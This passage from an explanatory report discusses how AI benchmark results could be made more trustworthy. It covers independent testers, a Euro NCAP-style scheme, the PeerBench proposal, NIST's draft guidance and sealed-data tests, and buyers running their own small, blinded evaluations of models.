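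Developers could give each new model to an outside tester at least a week before release, with a list of tests to run. The tester would use a standard harness, and the developer's own if asked, and promise in advance to publish both sets of results. It could also run a company's internal benchmark on rival models without making the tasks public. OpenAI's Expert-SWE would be a good candidate, since OpenAI published no scores for rivals.

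Having an independent tester run the benchmark would make it harder for the developer to hide a bad result, but the developer would still choose the tests. The tester would also have to confirm that it had received the same model customers would get, because Llama 4's Arena rating came from a different version than the one released. To stay independent, the tester would need several funders, so that no developer could shut it down by withdrawing its money.

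As a simpler first step, developers could agree on shared settings for public benchmarks and publish their results together. But even shared settings can favour some models, as Grok 4.5's results on the two versions of DeepSWE suggest.

Car safety offers a precedent. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997. Manufacturers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP updates its tests and states that ratings from different periods aren't comparable.

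An AI version of Euro NCAP would need private tasks, because a model that memorises a published test may not have improved at all, whereas a car designed to do well in a published crash test is at least safer in that kind of crash.

Wohnig and colleagues go further and propose PeerBench, a system that treats testing as a supervised exam. Reviewers from different organisations write and check secret tasks, and every model answers them in an identical sealed environment that records its answers. The organisers replace a fixed share of the tasks each round and release some of the old ones for study. Reviewers build up reputations and lose standing if they break the rules.

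A prototype of PeerBench is online, but the full system would need developers to cooperate, which they have little reason to do. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so testing it in a sealed environment would require the developer to hand over the model. The reputation system could also fail if enough reviewers colluded to favour one company.

### What official bodies offer

The closest official equivalent is NIST's programme of tests on sealed data. Organisations can submit their own private datasets and tasks, and NIST plans to publish a measure of uncertainty with each score. It hopes to eventually offer hundreds of tests, up from three at launch.

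A company can still build a benchmark when the government is involved. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, through a partnership with a NIST centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale has tested about 30 models. Scale has kept the questions private so that models can't be trained on them. It hopes to build more tests for the government, and almost half of Scale is owned by Meta, whose models such tests would cover.

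Official guidance has advanced faster than official testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark tested. The draft also warns that models with internet access can search for the answers. The Princeton comment supports the draft's advice to publish transcripts and asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

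In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science added its own guidance. The network advises evaluators to read some of the test questions themselves, use the same graders for every model, and record each change they make to the setup. But the guidance doesn't cover how to build a benchmark, test agents or interpret the results, the areas where company benchmarks have caused the most trouble.

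NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February. It covers uplift, or how much AI helps a person, rather than benchmark scores. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it and still advertise their results.

Government purchasing could give companies a stronger reason to cooperate. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluation when federal agencies obtain AI models. If large buyers required outside test results before signing a contract, a developer that refused would lose sales.

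### Testing models on a buyer's own work

Buyers can test models themselves without waiting for companies to make their benchmarks checkable. A shop that wants help answering complaints, for example, can collect 30 real ones, remove the customers' personal details, and have staff compare the models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. The test uses the shop's own work, and developers are unlikely to have trained their models on it.

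The buyer can also test each model through the service it plans to use, because scores can differ greatly between hosts. Stenstrom and colleagues ran an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, through three hosting companies, and it scored 26.1, 62.3 and 68.3 out of 100. The first host rejected requests with more than four images, though some tasks needed 13. The second cut off long answers. They tested each host only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a buyer relying on the model's leaderboard score would not have known about these limits.

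Checking models' work usually takes much more effort than running the models. Reviews in OpenAI's GDPval study took an average of 109 minutes each. At that rate, checking two models' work on 30 tasks would take about 109 hours. Checking short letters would take far less time, but someone would still have to write the grading rules and settle disagreements.

Software can reduce the work of writing questions. In *AI's new benchmark rule*, McConnon describes YourBench, a free tool from the AI platform Hugging Face that writes test questions from a company's own documents. Its developers recreated seven parts of MMLU, a well-known knowledge test, for less than $15 and got the same ranking of models. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, doubts that this will work for every kind of document: "Creating synthetic data is easy. Creating good synthetic data is hard." IBM sells AI products and has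 a similar tool, but her doubt is reasonable because recreating an exam is easier than capturing what makes a customer's complaint difficult.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports on a draft four-stage method from NIST for organisations that want to design their own assessments.

A buyer's test can also be wrong in the same ways as a company's. On a test of 30 pass-or-fail tasks, two models with success rates around 40% would have to differ by about 18 points for the gap to be statistically significant, even if their results had a correlation of 0.5. A buyer can therefore use a small test to rule out a bad model, but often can't use it to choose between two good ones.

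The choice of tasks can be unfair too. Many buyers will start with the requests that their current model got wrong, because staff remember those. This puts the current model at a disadvantage, just as Meta's filter did to the model Meta used to select prompts for AdvancedIF. The shop would do better to draw its 30 complaints at random from the past year, including the easy ones.
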